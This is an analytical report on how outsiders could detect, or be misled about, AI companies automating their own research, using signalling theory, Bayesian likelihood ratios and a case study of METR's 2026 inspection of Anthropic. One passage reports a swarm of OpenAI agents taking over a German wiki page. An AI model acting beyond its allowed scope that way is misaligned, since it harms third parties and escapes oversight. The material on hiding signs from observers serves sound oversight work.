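# How easily an AI developer could hide or explain away signs that it is automating its own research

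## What research automation is and what outsiders might see of it

Research automation means that AI systems do a large share of the work of developing better AI, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models, all expect to reach an advanced form of it within a few years. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any human would set off an "intelligence explosion", because it could design still better machines. Research automation at AI companies today is more gradual, but it still matters to outsiders because a company whose models help build their successors may move faster than governments, competitors or the public can follow, and most of the evidence of how much research it has automated is inside the company.

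### From coding help to directing research

Definitions of research automation vary widely. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with company researchers, officials and academics. It defines automation as any use of AI that speeds up AI research. This is too broad for an outside observer, because every leading developer would meet it. The report's ladder of tasks is more useful. It starts with engineering, then moves up to conducting experiments, proposing them, and finally strategy, and it reduces fairly naturally to three degrees of automation.

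The lowest level of research automation is coding help, where a model writes or repairs code and a person decides what the code is for. Anthropic reported in a June 2026 post, *When AI builds itself*, that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic conceded that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and human review of the code had become a new bottleneck.

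The next step up from coding help is agents that run experiments. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools. Someone gives it a goal and a measure of success, and it writes a test, runs it, reads the result and tries again. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these multiples don't carry over to real training runs, but the comparison suggests that this kind of work no longer needs a person.

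At the highest degree of automation, agents direct research by choosing which questions to pursue, which results to trust and when to give up. People still lead this part of the work. Anthropic had a group of agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed about 23%. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

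A company can automate different research tasks to different degrees. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, splits the work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). An average of such ratings can mislead. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that one task only humans can do, such as setting the overall direction, may limit the pace of all the research. Automating that last task would then speed up the research dramatically but barely change the average.

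### Why it need not show in products

When an AI developer automates its research, it produces a better model, which is a file the company can run on its own machines without showing it to anyone. Automation in a factory is easier for outsiders to notice because the factory ships more goods.

A better model also doesn't necessarily require more hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, separates progress that comes from more computing power from progress in software (model designs, training methods, data and the like). Drawing on several earlier estimates, it concludes that software gains double the efficiency of language models about every six months. At that rate, the same chips do about four times as much after a year, and automated research could raise the rate. The developer can use the gain to make a cheaper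 model of the same quality or a more capable one at the same cost, and it can keep either model to itself.

Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. This creates an internal–external gap, the difference in ability between the best model a company uses itself and the best one it sells. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Five days later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, it revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Customers could not have inferred from using Astra that the stronger model existed.

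Totals can also hide a change in how chips are used. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips allotted to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2% the following week, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Someone monitoring the data centres' power supply would probably not have noticed the change.

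### The external signs

An external sign is anything outsiders can observe that is more likely if a company is automating its research than if it is not. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of automation. Most need the company's own records, but they think outsiders could start measuring two of them, the number of researchers and the distribution of compute, from public sources. The table adds other traces that a company leaves in the ordinary course of business. "Serving" in the first row means running models for customers, rather than training them or using them for the company's own research.

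| External sign | How research automation would lead to it | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Serving capacity | Research agents compete with customers for chips. Chan and colleagues expect compute to shift towards internal use, which can leave customers with tighter limits or slower service. | Demand has outgrown supply |
| Releases | Better models exist sooner. The public sees larger or more frequent steps, or the company holds its best model back for longer, as Toner and colleagues think it may. | A bigger training run; longer safety testing |
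| Publications | Research methods become the company's main advantage, and it publishes fewer of them. | Ordinary commercial secrecy: many developers stopped disclosing training compute back in 2024 |
| Hiring and headcount | Agents take over the tasks of junior engineers. The company hires fewer of them, and perhaps more senior scientists. | Funding cycles, the labour market, a change of strategy |
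| Chips and power | More agents running more experiments need more compute, whose share of research spending rises against salaries. | Larger training runs, dearer chips, waste |
| Capital raised | The company has to pay for that compute in advance, and faster research gives investors a reason to fund it. | Growth in paying customers |
| Staff talk | Researchers are the first to notice that their own work has changed. Some talk, post or resign. | Enthusiasm, or general alarm about AI |

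The sign in the headcount row may be misleading for years. Human labour tends to become more valuable while progress is limited by work that only people can do, so Chan and colleagues warn that the number of researchers could stay high or even grow until automation is nearly complete. Toner and colleagues add that a company may sideline its employees well before it changes whom it hires and fires.

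Public statements by staff have a different weakness, which is that they may not include any measure of how much of the research AI is doing. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Their posts are good evidence of what two well-placed people fear, but the parts Axios quoted include no such measure.

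### Four ways of masking a sign

The simplest way to hide signs of research automation is suppression, which means keeping them from appearing at all. A company can do this by publishing nothing and binding its staff to confidentiality. Suppression can fail when the company's AI systems act in public. In September 2026, evidence emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, an incident the company had not disclosed (Fortune, 2026).

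A cover explanation is an innocent reason offered for a sign that people have already seen, for instance that chips are scarce or that layoffs save money. It may be true. Release smoothing means timing and sizing public releases so that they show an even pace while internal progress speeds up. Finally, a developer can move the work onto third-party compute, which another firm owns or operates, so that the developer's own sites account for less of the total. Developers also rent compute for ordinary reasons, so renting alone proves little.

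### Announcement is the rule for now

Developers currently announce research automation more than they hide it. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly set deadlines of September 2026 for an "intern-level" research assistant and March 2028 for a "legitimate AI researcher", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person several days. This is an agent that runs experiments, in the terms used above.

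OpenAI published several figures with the claim. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday; before June the ratio had been below one. The median researcher by use of agents consumed more than $600 of model output a day at the prices customers pay. Fewer people were asking colleagues for technical help on an internal channel. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The 3.1 figure therefore measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers agents could replace, a distinction that eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* also draws.

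Anthropic has been similarly open. In May 2026 it promised to publish more about how AI was speeding up its work, and in November it told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, in a securities filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI still choose what to release. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track their progress publicly, but says it will balance its own openness against security and the protection of proprietary information.

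### Motives for secrecy and against it

Once agents direct research, a developer's reasons for secrecy could outweigh its reasons for disclosure. Security is probably the strongest reason. A hostile state that stole such a system could use it to catch up quickly, and measures against theft, such as giving fewer people access and saying less about what exists, also keep information from the public. The company's own government might insist on secrecy if it saw a military advantage. A developer might also worry that news of self-reinforcing progress in its research would push rivals to spend more, especially if they expect the winner to take everything. Public alarm about catastrophe or lost jobs might lead officials to halt the work or nationalise the company, and Chan and colleagues likewise note that developers could understate automation for fear of government intervention. An international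 pause would strengthen these motives, since a developer that secretly continued could take the lead, and Anthropic itself describes training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

But developers also have financial reasons to reveal their progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock-market prospectus as the company telling investors that its core business plan is "closing the loop", having AI build its successors, and that it will lose to its rivals without this. By his figures, the company had $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. A company with commitments that large will need to raise more outside money or grow its revenue very quickly, and hiding its progress would mean giving up its best argument to investors. A famous product also attracts recruits. Customers bring in revenue, and their use of a model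 may help the developer train the next one.

These restraints weaken as automation advances. A company whose agents do most of the work needs fewer recruits, and AI workers may keep secrets better than people. The company can also keep selling weaker models to the public while reserving its best for research. Having customers would then make its general line of work hard to hide, but not its strongest system.

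There are serious objections to this picture. Progress may accelerate gradually and predictably, leaving no sudden event to conceal. The usual answer is that if a company keeps releasing models at the same intervals, steady acceleration inside will look like ever larger jumps outside. That is true of ability but perhaps less so of usefulness, because beyond a certain point a cleverer model may make little difference to most customers. Competition could also reduce the value of a secret lead, since investors would be reluctant to pay for one if cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do. Sceptics also expect only the largest developers to be capable of automating their research, which would leave outsiders with one or two companies to watch. Finally, developers have tended to be open so far, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because people still direct the research and the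 motives for secrecy are comparatively weak.

### The reverse error

An observer who looks only for concealment can be misled by a company that exaggerates its automation. Toner and colleagues note that developers have some incentive to share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic published its June post while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* had already called the company's May announcement partly "a positioning play". Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic did not say how much of its models' recent improvement came from AI doing the research and how much from additional compute, more data and research led by people.

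Without that breakdown, a company can report every figure accurately and still lead readers to overestimate what automation has achieved. Toner and colleagues did, however, check the companies' public accounts against private conversations with researchers, and concluded that heavy use of AI tools in AI research is real and widespread. The main thing companies could exaggerate is how much faster the research goes as a result.

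## How to rate a sign by the cost of hiding or faking it

Developers can hide research automation or exaggerate it, so an outsider has to decide how far to trust each external sign. International relations scholars have long faced the same problem, because governments judge one another's strength and plans from behaviour that the other side may have staged. Much of their answer, applied to AI companies, is that a sign deserves more trust if a company would have to give up a lot to hide or fake it.

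### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action whose meaning rests on an understanding between the parties, such as a diplomatic note. The sender can issue one whether or not it is true. An index is a statement or action that observers treat as evidence in itself, because they believe it is "inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions". Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote this definition in a 2022 collection of tributes that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. A developer's press release about its AI researchers is a signal, while the electricity its data centres draw is an index of how much computing they do.

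The definition depends on what observers believe, and they may be wrong about the link. A profile of Jervis, *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, describes indices more strongly, as too costly or too integral to an actor's make-up to fake. Few real indices meet that standard. Researcher headcount, for example, could stay high until automation is nearly complete, even though it looks like an index of automation.

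### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence borrowed the terms "index" and "signal" from Jervis and worked out when a signal that anyone can send is still informative. In his model, an employer cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. An index is an attribute the applicant cannot change, such as age, and a signal is one the applicant can change at some cost, such as education. Education distinguishes more productive applicants from the rest only if it costs them less. If it cost everyone the same, applicants offered the same wages would all get the same amount of education.

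Spence's example has two groups of workers. Each worker produces 1 unit of value in the first group and 2 in the second. A level of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who meets the requirement is left with 2 − y\*, which is worse than 1 if y\* is above 1. A more productive worker is left with 2 − y\*/2, which is better than 1 if y\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. Spence's costs include time and mental strain as well as money.

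OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an unreleased model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, Axios reported. A company with a strong enough model can easily produce a correct proof, while a company without one almost certainly can't, so a proof is much better evidence of the model's ability than a press statement. It is weaker evidence that the model does AI research.

A developer that is concealing automation wants to look ordinary, unlike Spence's able applicants, who want employers to recognise their ability. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* models a similar situation between states. A strong state in a crisis will get a better deal if its opponent knows it is strong, but it would do better in a war if the opponent had thought it weak and failed to prepare. Slantchev shows that it may therefore pretend to be weak during the bargaining.

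With a developer of this kind, Spence's condition applies to the absence of a sign. Suppose that looking ordinary is worth 1 unit to any company. An observer can trust the absence of a sign if keeping it absent costs an ordinary company less than 1 and an automating company more than 1. Generous service to customers might meet this condition. A company with spare chips loses little by providing it, but a company whose research agents are short of chips has to slow its research to do so. Saying nothing about automation costs either company very little, so an observer can't easily use silence to tell them apart.

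Statements that take no money or effort to make can still be informative if they have consequences. Trager points out in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat may damage the whole relationship between two states, so a less determined state has reason not to make one it doesn't mean. A developer that announces it has crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research likewise risks attracting regulators. It also risks its reputation for honesty, since the leading AI developers make public statements constantly, unlike Spence's job applicants, who are in the market too rarely to build such a reputation. Concern for reputation restrains developers only to the extent that somebody can eventually find out whether a statement was false.

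### How an index stops working

An index can stop working once the sender learns that others are watching it. In December 1995, satellite images showed American analysts that India was preparing a nuclear test at its Pokhran range. According to *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021), the US ambassador demanded that India stop, and showed Indian officials the images when they asked why he suspected a test. India suspended the preparations, but its officials now knew which movements of vehicles and equipment had revealed them.

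Three years later, crews at Pokhran worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its old parking spots by dawn. They covered the shafts with netting and the sensor cables with sand and plants. Visiting scientists wore fatigues to look like maintenance troops from above. India also disguised a minor missile test at another range, more than a thousand miles away, as preparations for a ballistic missile launch, and American satellites reportedly concentrated on that. The three nuclear tests on May 11, 1998, took the US government completely by surprise.

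India could not hide the shock waves, which seismic stations picked up. The readings also helped outsiders check whether India was exaggerating. Burr (2013), writing for the National Security Archive, notes that India claimed a total yield of slightly over 55 kilotons for the three tests, while some Western scientists put it at 10 to 15. But the seismic record came too late to warn anyone, and outside instruments did not register two more tests that India announced for May 13.

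Burr's account also suggests that the deception only partly explains the surprise. Satellite images could have given early warning in 1998, but nobody analysed them in time. Specialists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had played down India's technical readiness, and their view was influential. An outsider who misses a sign of research automation may similarly have been looking elsewhere, or have already decided that automation was unlikely.

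An index fails in the way the satellite images did only if the sender knows which trace observers rely on and can alter it. AI developers can easily find out what observers look for, since researchers publish lists of proposed measures. Observers should therefore favour traces that a company cannot alter even when it knows about them. Records from before anyone discussed the sign publicly are also useful. Clark advises analysts to treat any source that the other side understands in detail as a possible channel for deception.

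### The arithmetic of a sign

The likelihood ratio measures how informative an observation is. It is how many times more probable the observation is if a company is automating its research than if it is not. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, an article published by the CIA, calls this the "diagnosticity" of evidence and describes analysts using it to compare hypotheses such as imminent war and no imminent war. After the starting estimate, the analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, and a computer stored the current odds and multiplied them by that ratio. If the odds of automation start at 1 to 4 (a 20% probability), an observation with a ratio of 4 makes them even (50%).

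Three probabilities are enough for a simple version. Let p be the chance that a sign arises if the company is automating its research, and q the chance that it arises if the company is not. Let s be the chance that an automating company suppresses the sign. For simplicity, assume for now that a company with nothing to hide never suppresses it. An observer then sees the sign with probability p(1 − s) under automation and q without it, which gives these two ratios:

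Sign seen: p(1 − s) / q

Sign not seen: (1 − p(1 − s)) / (1 − q)

The table works through an example with p at 0.8. The final column shows how an initial probability of 20% changes.

| Case | q | s | Ratio if seen | Ratio if not seen | New probability (seen / not seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 50% / 6% |
| Suppression half the time | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 33% / 16% |
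| Suppression three-quarters of the time | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 20% / 20% |
| A common innocent cause | 0.6 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 25% / 11% |

Suppression makes both seeing the sign and not seeing it weaker evidence. At s = 0.75 the sign is worthless, because an observer is equally likely to see it at either kind of company. In general this happens when s equals 1 − q/p. Above that level, seeing the sign is evidence against automation. At s = 0.9, for example, the ratio for seeing it is 0.4, since an automating company would probably have hidden it.

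That reversal assumes that innocent companies hide nothing, which is often false. Many developers keep their research methods and training compute secret whether or not they are automating their research. If both kinds of company suppress the sign half the time, the ratio for not seeing it is about 0.67, so not seeing it is still weak evidence. But the ratio for seeing it returns to 4, because suppression halves the chance of a sighting in both cases. A sign that leaks out of a company that is secretive about everything is therefore as informative as it would have been without the secrecy.

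### Explanations and fakes

A cover explanation changes q instead of s. If it convinces the observer that the innocent cause it offers is common, q rises. In the table's last row, raising q from 0.2 to 0.6 reduces the ratio for a sighting from 4 to 1.33. This weakens a sighting as evidence more than suppressing the sign half the time would, but it weakens the sign's absence less, because most automating companies would still have shown the sign.

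The company's statement doesn't raise q by itself. If the observer already allowed for chip shortages when setting q at 0.2, hearing about one adds nothing unless shortages are more common than the observer thought. An automating company might also offer the same explanation as readily as an honest one. The explanation would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the observer would need separate evidence that the shortage exists and is large enough to produce the sign.

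Faking also raises q, the chance of seeing the sign without automation. Suppose a company that is not automating has a 25% chance of faking the sign when it would not otherwise appear. If q was 0.2, it rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4, and the ratio for a sighting falls from 4 to 2. Announcements are easy to fake, unlike computer-checked proofs.

### Where the numbers come from

This method's weak point is that p, q and s are guesses. The employer in Spence's model can correct mistaken beliefs about education after eventually seeing how productive each new worker is. Outsiders watching AI developers seldom get such a correction, because there are only a few leading companies and the extent of automation inside them may stay unknown for years.

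Ranges are therefore better than single figures. If p lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and q between 0.1 and 0.4, the ratio for an unsuppressed sighting could be anywhere from 1.5 to 9. The observer can say that the sign favours automation, but not by how much. If the range extends below 1, the observer can't say whether the sign counts for or against automation.

The observer should also write the estimates down before looking at the evidence. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis proposes that the more ambiguous the data, the more a person's existing theory affects how they interpret it. After a hiring freeze, someone who already suspects the company can easily remember hiring freezes as rare.

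Two signs with a ratio of 4 each give a combined ratio of 16 if they are independent, meaning that within each hypothesis one sign is no more likely when the other is present. Signs from one company often aren't independent, because a large investment can pay for both chips and new staff, and a single order from management can stop both publications and interviews. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together because each has different weaknesses, which is a good reason to choose signs with different causes and different record-keepers.

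### Five questions for any sign

Observers differ in which signs they find convincing. Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and an organisation's interests and practices affect which indicators people regard as credible when they judge an adversary's intentions. An energy analyst may similarly trust power data too much, and a journalist may trust sources inside the company too much. Putting the same questions to every sign reduces this problem. These five help to estimate s, the chance that a company successfully suppresses it:

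1. Who controls the sign? A developer can change its own website whenever it likes, but it cannot edit a supplier's accounts.
2. How many outside parties hold a record of it? The company has to keep each of them quiet or mislead them, and an observer who suspects one record can compare it with another.
3. What revenue or speed does hiding it cost? The cost has to be set against what secrecy is worth to the company. A developer might accept slower research for a month before an important vote in parliament and refuse to accept it for a year.
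4. What law does hiding it break? Staying silent is often legal where a false statement is not. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that the new transparency laws for AI did little to expose signs of research automation, so for many signs the answer may be none.
5. How long can the company keep it up? India had to conceal its 1998 preparations for a few months at most. A company with an 80% chance of hiding a sign in any one year has only about a 51% chance of hiding it for three years, if the years are independent.

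The answers can conflict. A company may fully control a sign, such as the speed of its service to paying customers, and still be unable to afford hiding it. The highest cost then matters most, because one requirement the company cannot afford is enough to stop it from hiding the sign.

### A stopped blog and a new power connection

A developer's research blog might go quiet because the company is automating its research and wants to protect the methods that make it faster. The company could hide this sign by continuing to post minor results. It controls the blog completely, and readers and web archives have records only of what it published. It could continue indefinitely, since routine posts take only a little staff time and sacrifice no revenue, and replacing important findings with minor ones would not normally break any law.

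A new high-capacity power connection for a data centre is hard to hide, because the utility that supplies it, the grid operator and the local permit office may all have records. Building without the connection would mean finding another source of power or moving the work elsewhere, and either could delay the research. False statements in a permit application may be illegal. The developer would also have to keep hiding the connection after the site opens, because the site will draw power for years. A developer could use another firm's site to keep its own name off the records, but the connection would remain visible.

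The power connection rates far better than the blog on these five questions, but it may be no better as evidence of research automation. Almost any growing developer will need new connections, because serving more customers and training larger models under human direction both require a lot of power. For illustration, if p is 0.95, q is 0.9 and s is 0.05, the ratio for seeing a new connection is 1.00. For the blog, p might be 0.6, q 0.4 and s 0.3, which gives 1.05. Both ratios are so close to 1 that neither sign should change anyone's mind about whether the developer is automating its research.

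### Hard to hide is not the same as informative

How hard a sign is to hide depends on s, while how informative it would be if nobody hid it depends on p and q. Observers easily confuse the two because a sign that a company could not have hidden feels like strong evidence. The power connection is strong evidence that the developer expects to use a lot of electricity at that site, but very weak evidence of whether people or AI systems will choose the experiments.

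Some signs are informative but easy to hide, such as a shift of compute from customers to the company's own use of its models. Chan and colleagues rate this measure as highly sensitive because it would show competitors the company's resources and how productive its research is. They expect companies to publish good results on tests of AI research ability because they help with marketing and recruitment. Those results are easy to obtain, but they measure what a model can do under test conditions, not how much of the company's research it does.

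An observer can sometimes make a sign that is hard to hide more informative by narrowing it. Growth in a company's total power supply has many innocent causes, but growth in power use well beyond what customers and known training runs could explain has fewer, so q is lower. Narrowing the sign also raises s, because outsiders have to estimate how much computing goes to customers, and the company controls much of the information they would use. With p at 0.8, q at 0.3 and s at 0.4, the ratio for seeing unexplained growth is 1.6. On these figures, the narrower sign is worth the extra work even though the company could hide it 40% of the time, but it would be worth nothing if s rose above about 0.63.

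## What outsiders could see at Anthropic in 2026, compared with what inspectors saw

Outsiders rarely find out whether they read a company's external signs correctly, because almost nobody can compare those signs with internal records. In 2026 Anthropic allowed such a comparison. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

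### The inspection

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw measurements from separate stages of training and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the dates on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees as especially useful. With these dates, METR could put public models and models that Anthropic never sold on the same timeline.

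METR's access was limited. It worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

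METR still had much more access in the November assessment than it had been getting, and it had sole control of its methods and conclusions. For its September evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, and Anthropic could edit the summary. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

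### How the capability index works

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. A simple average would not work because nobody runs every model on every benchmark, and strong models get nearly perfect scores on the easy ones.

The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the solution, item response theory, a method that also underlies many school and university tests. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In a common form of the method, a model of ability C has this expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D:

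1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The analyst fits C, D and a to all the known results together, so each model needs results on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link Anthropic's data to Epoch's public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

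The analyst looks for acceleration by plotting the scores against time, fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the index gained twice as many points per year after the breakpoint as before it. But the size of a point depends partly on what the analyst assumes about the spread of task difficulty, and an assumption that stretches the top of the scale can make steady progress look like acceleration.

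### The estimate and its range

METR's main analysis gave a ratio of 1.9 from October 2025 onwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis, such as a different assumption about task difficulty, gave ratios from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

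The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the other developers' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's pace.

METR's overall judgement of "about twice" draws on the index and other evidence, some of which is not public. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its team did not all agree. The judgement also applies only to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a reason to think this limit matters. It compares estimates of the length of task that models can finish 80% of the time, measured by how long a person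 would need. The length extrapolated from index scores is 33 times what OpenAI found in its own research work and 41 times what Google found. These ratios compare task lengths, not how fast they are growing, but they suggest that benchmark gains may carry over poorly to research.

### Three views of the same company

| Evidence | Who had it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of public models | Anyone | Anthropic's models improved unusually fast at some point after late 2025. A one-off jump fits. |
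| Scores of internal models as well | METR, then readers of its graph | A jump alone no longer fits well. The pace itself seems to have risen. |
| The redacted material | METR and Anthropic | METR's judgement that the pace has about doubled, mostly because of AI |

Outsiders began arguing about the public scores in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post from that spring, estimated that Anthropic's index had gained about 8 points in the two months since the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Such a gain used to take about six months. The size of the acceleration depended on where the analyst put the breakpoint. With a break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With a break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose by a factor of 4.28.

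The post concluded that the jump was probably an outlier. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, seemed to support this because it scored only about 1 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, probably too soon for any research done with the stronger model to have improved Opus 4.7.

A one-off jump and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart early on because there are few data points. Researchers can test for both, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* includes statistical models that allow either a shift in level or a change of slope. Suppose the old pace was 15.5 points a year. A lasting rise to 28.8 would put the index 6 points ahead of its old trend after about five months and 13.3 points ahead after a year. A one-off jump of 6 points would leave it 6 points ahead at both times.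 An observer with only a few noisy scores from the first half-year can't know which has happened.

Internal models helped because they added more recent points to the record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a valid case for a single step at Mythos with no other change in pace. Adding the newest internal models, which METR's graph identifies only by labels such as "Model 2", raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9. More importantly, it made the single step much less plausible.

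They did not remove it altogether. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. If so, the internal models add less independent evidence than the number of points on the graph suggests.

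The public record also showed more than this comparison implies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024) that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is visible in Epoch's ordinary index, without AECI or any internal model. So outsiders could have noticed that Anthropic had sped up, but they couldn't have learned why from the scores.

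### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about the question. METR thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". This is closer to agents that run experiments than to agents that direct research on the ladder of automation described earlier.

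nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress on the index also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at that time to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, so its later acceleration may be the same improvement in training, arriving a year or so late. Nothing in the public scores rules this out.

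METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That leaves the compute that researchers use for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of their product:

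pace ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If AI makes researchers four times as productive with the same chips, the pace doubles. If AI contributes nothing but the company gives them twice as many chips as the usual growth would, the pace still rises by a factor of 1.41. Extra experiment compute could therefore explain part of the speed-up, even though training compute does not. Hiring could also explain some of it. Of the eleven researchers dprkay counts as quoted in METR's report, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest.

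Some direct evidence also points to AI's role. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more with AI. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra calculates that AI would need to multiply researchers' labour by about ten to double overall progress, which is close to the poll average.

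However, the agreement depends on the model. In April, a similar poll put the uplift at about 4, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought a fourfold uplift was already enough to make progress 1.75 times as fast. An outsider could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same poll result, depending on which conversion they used.

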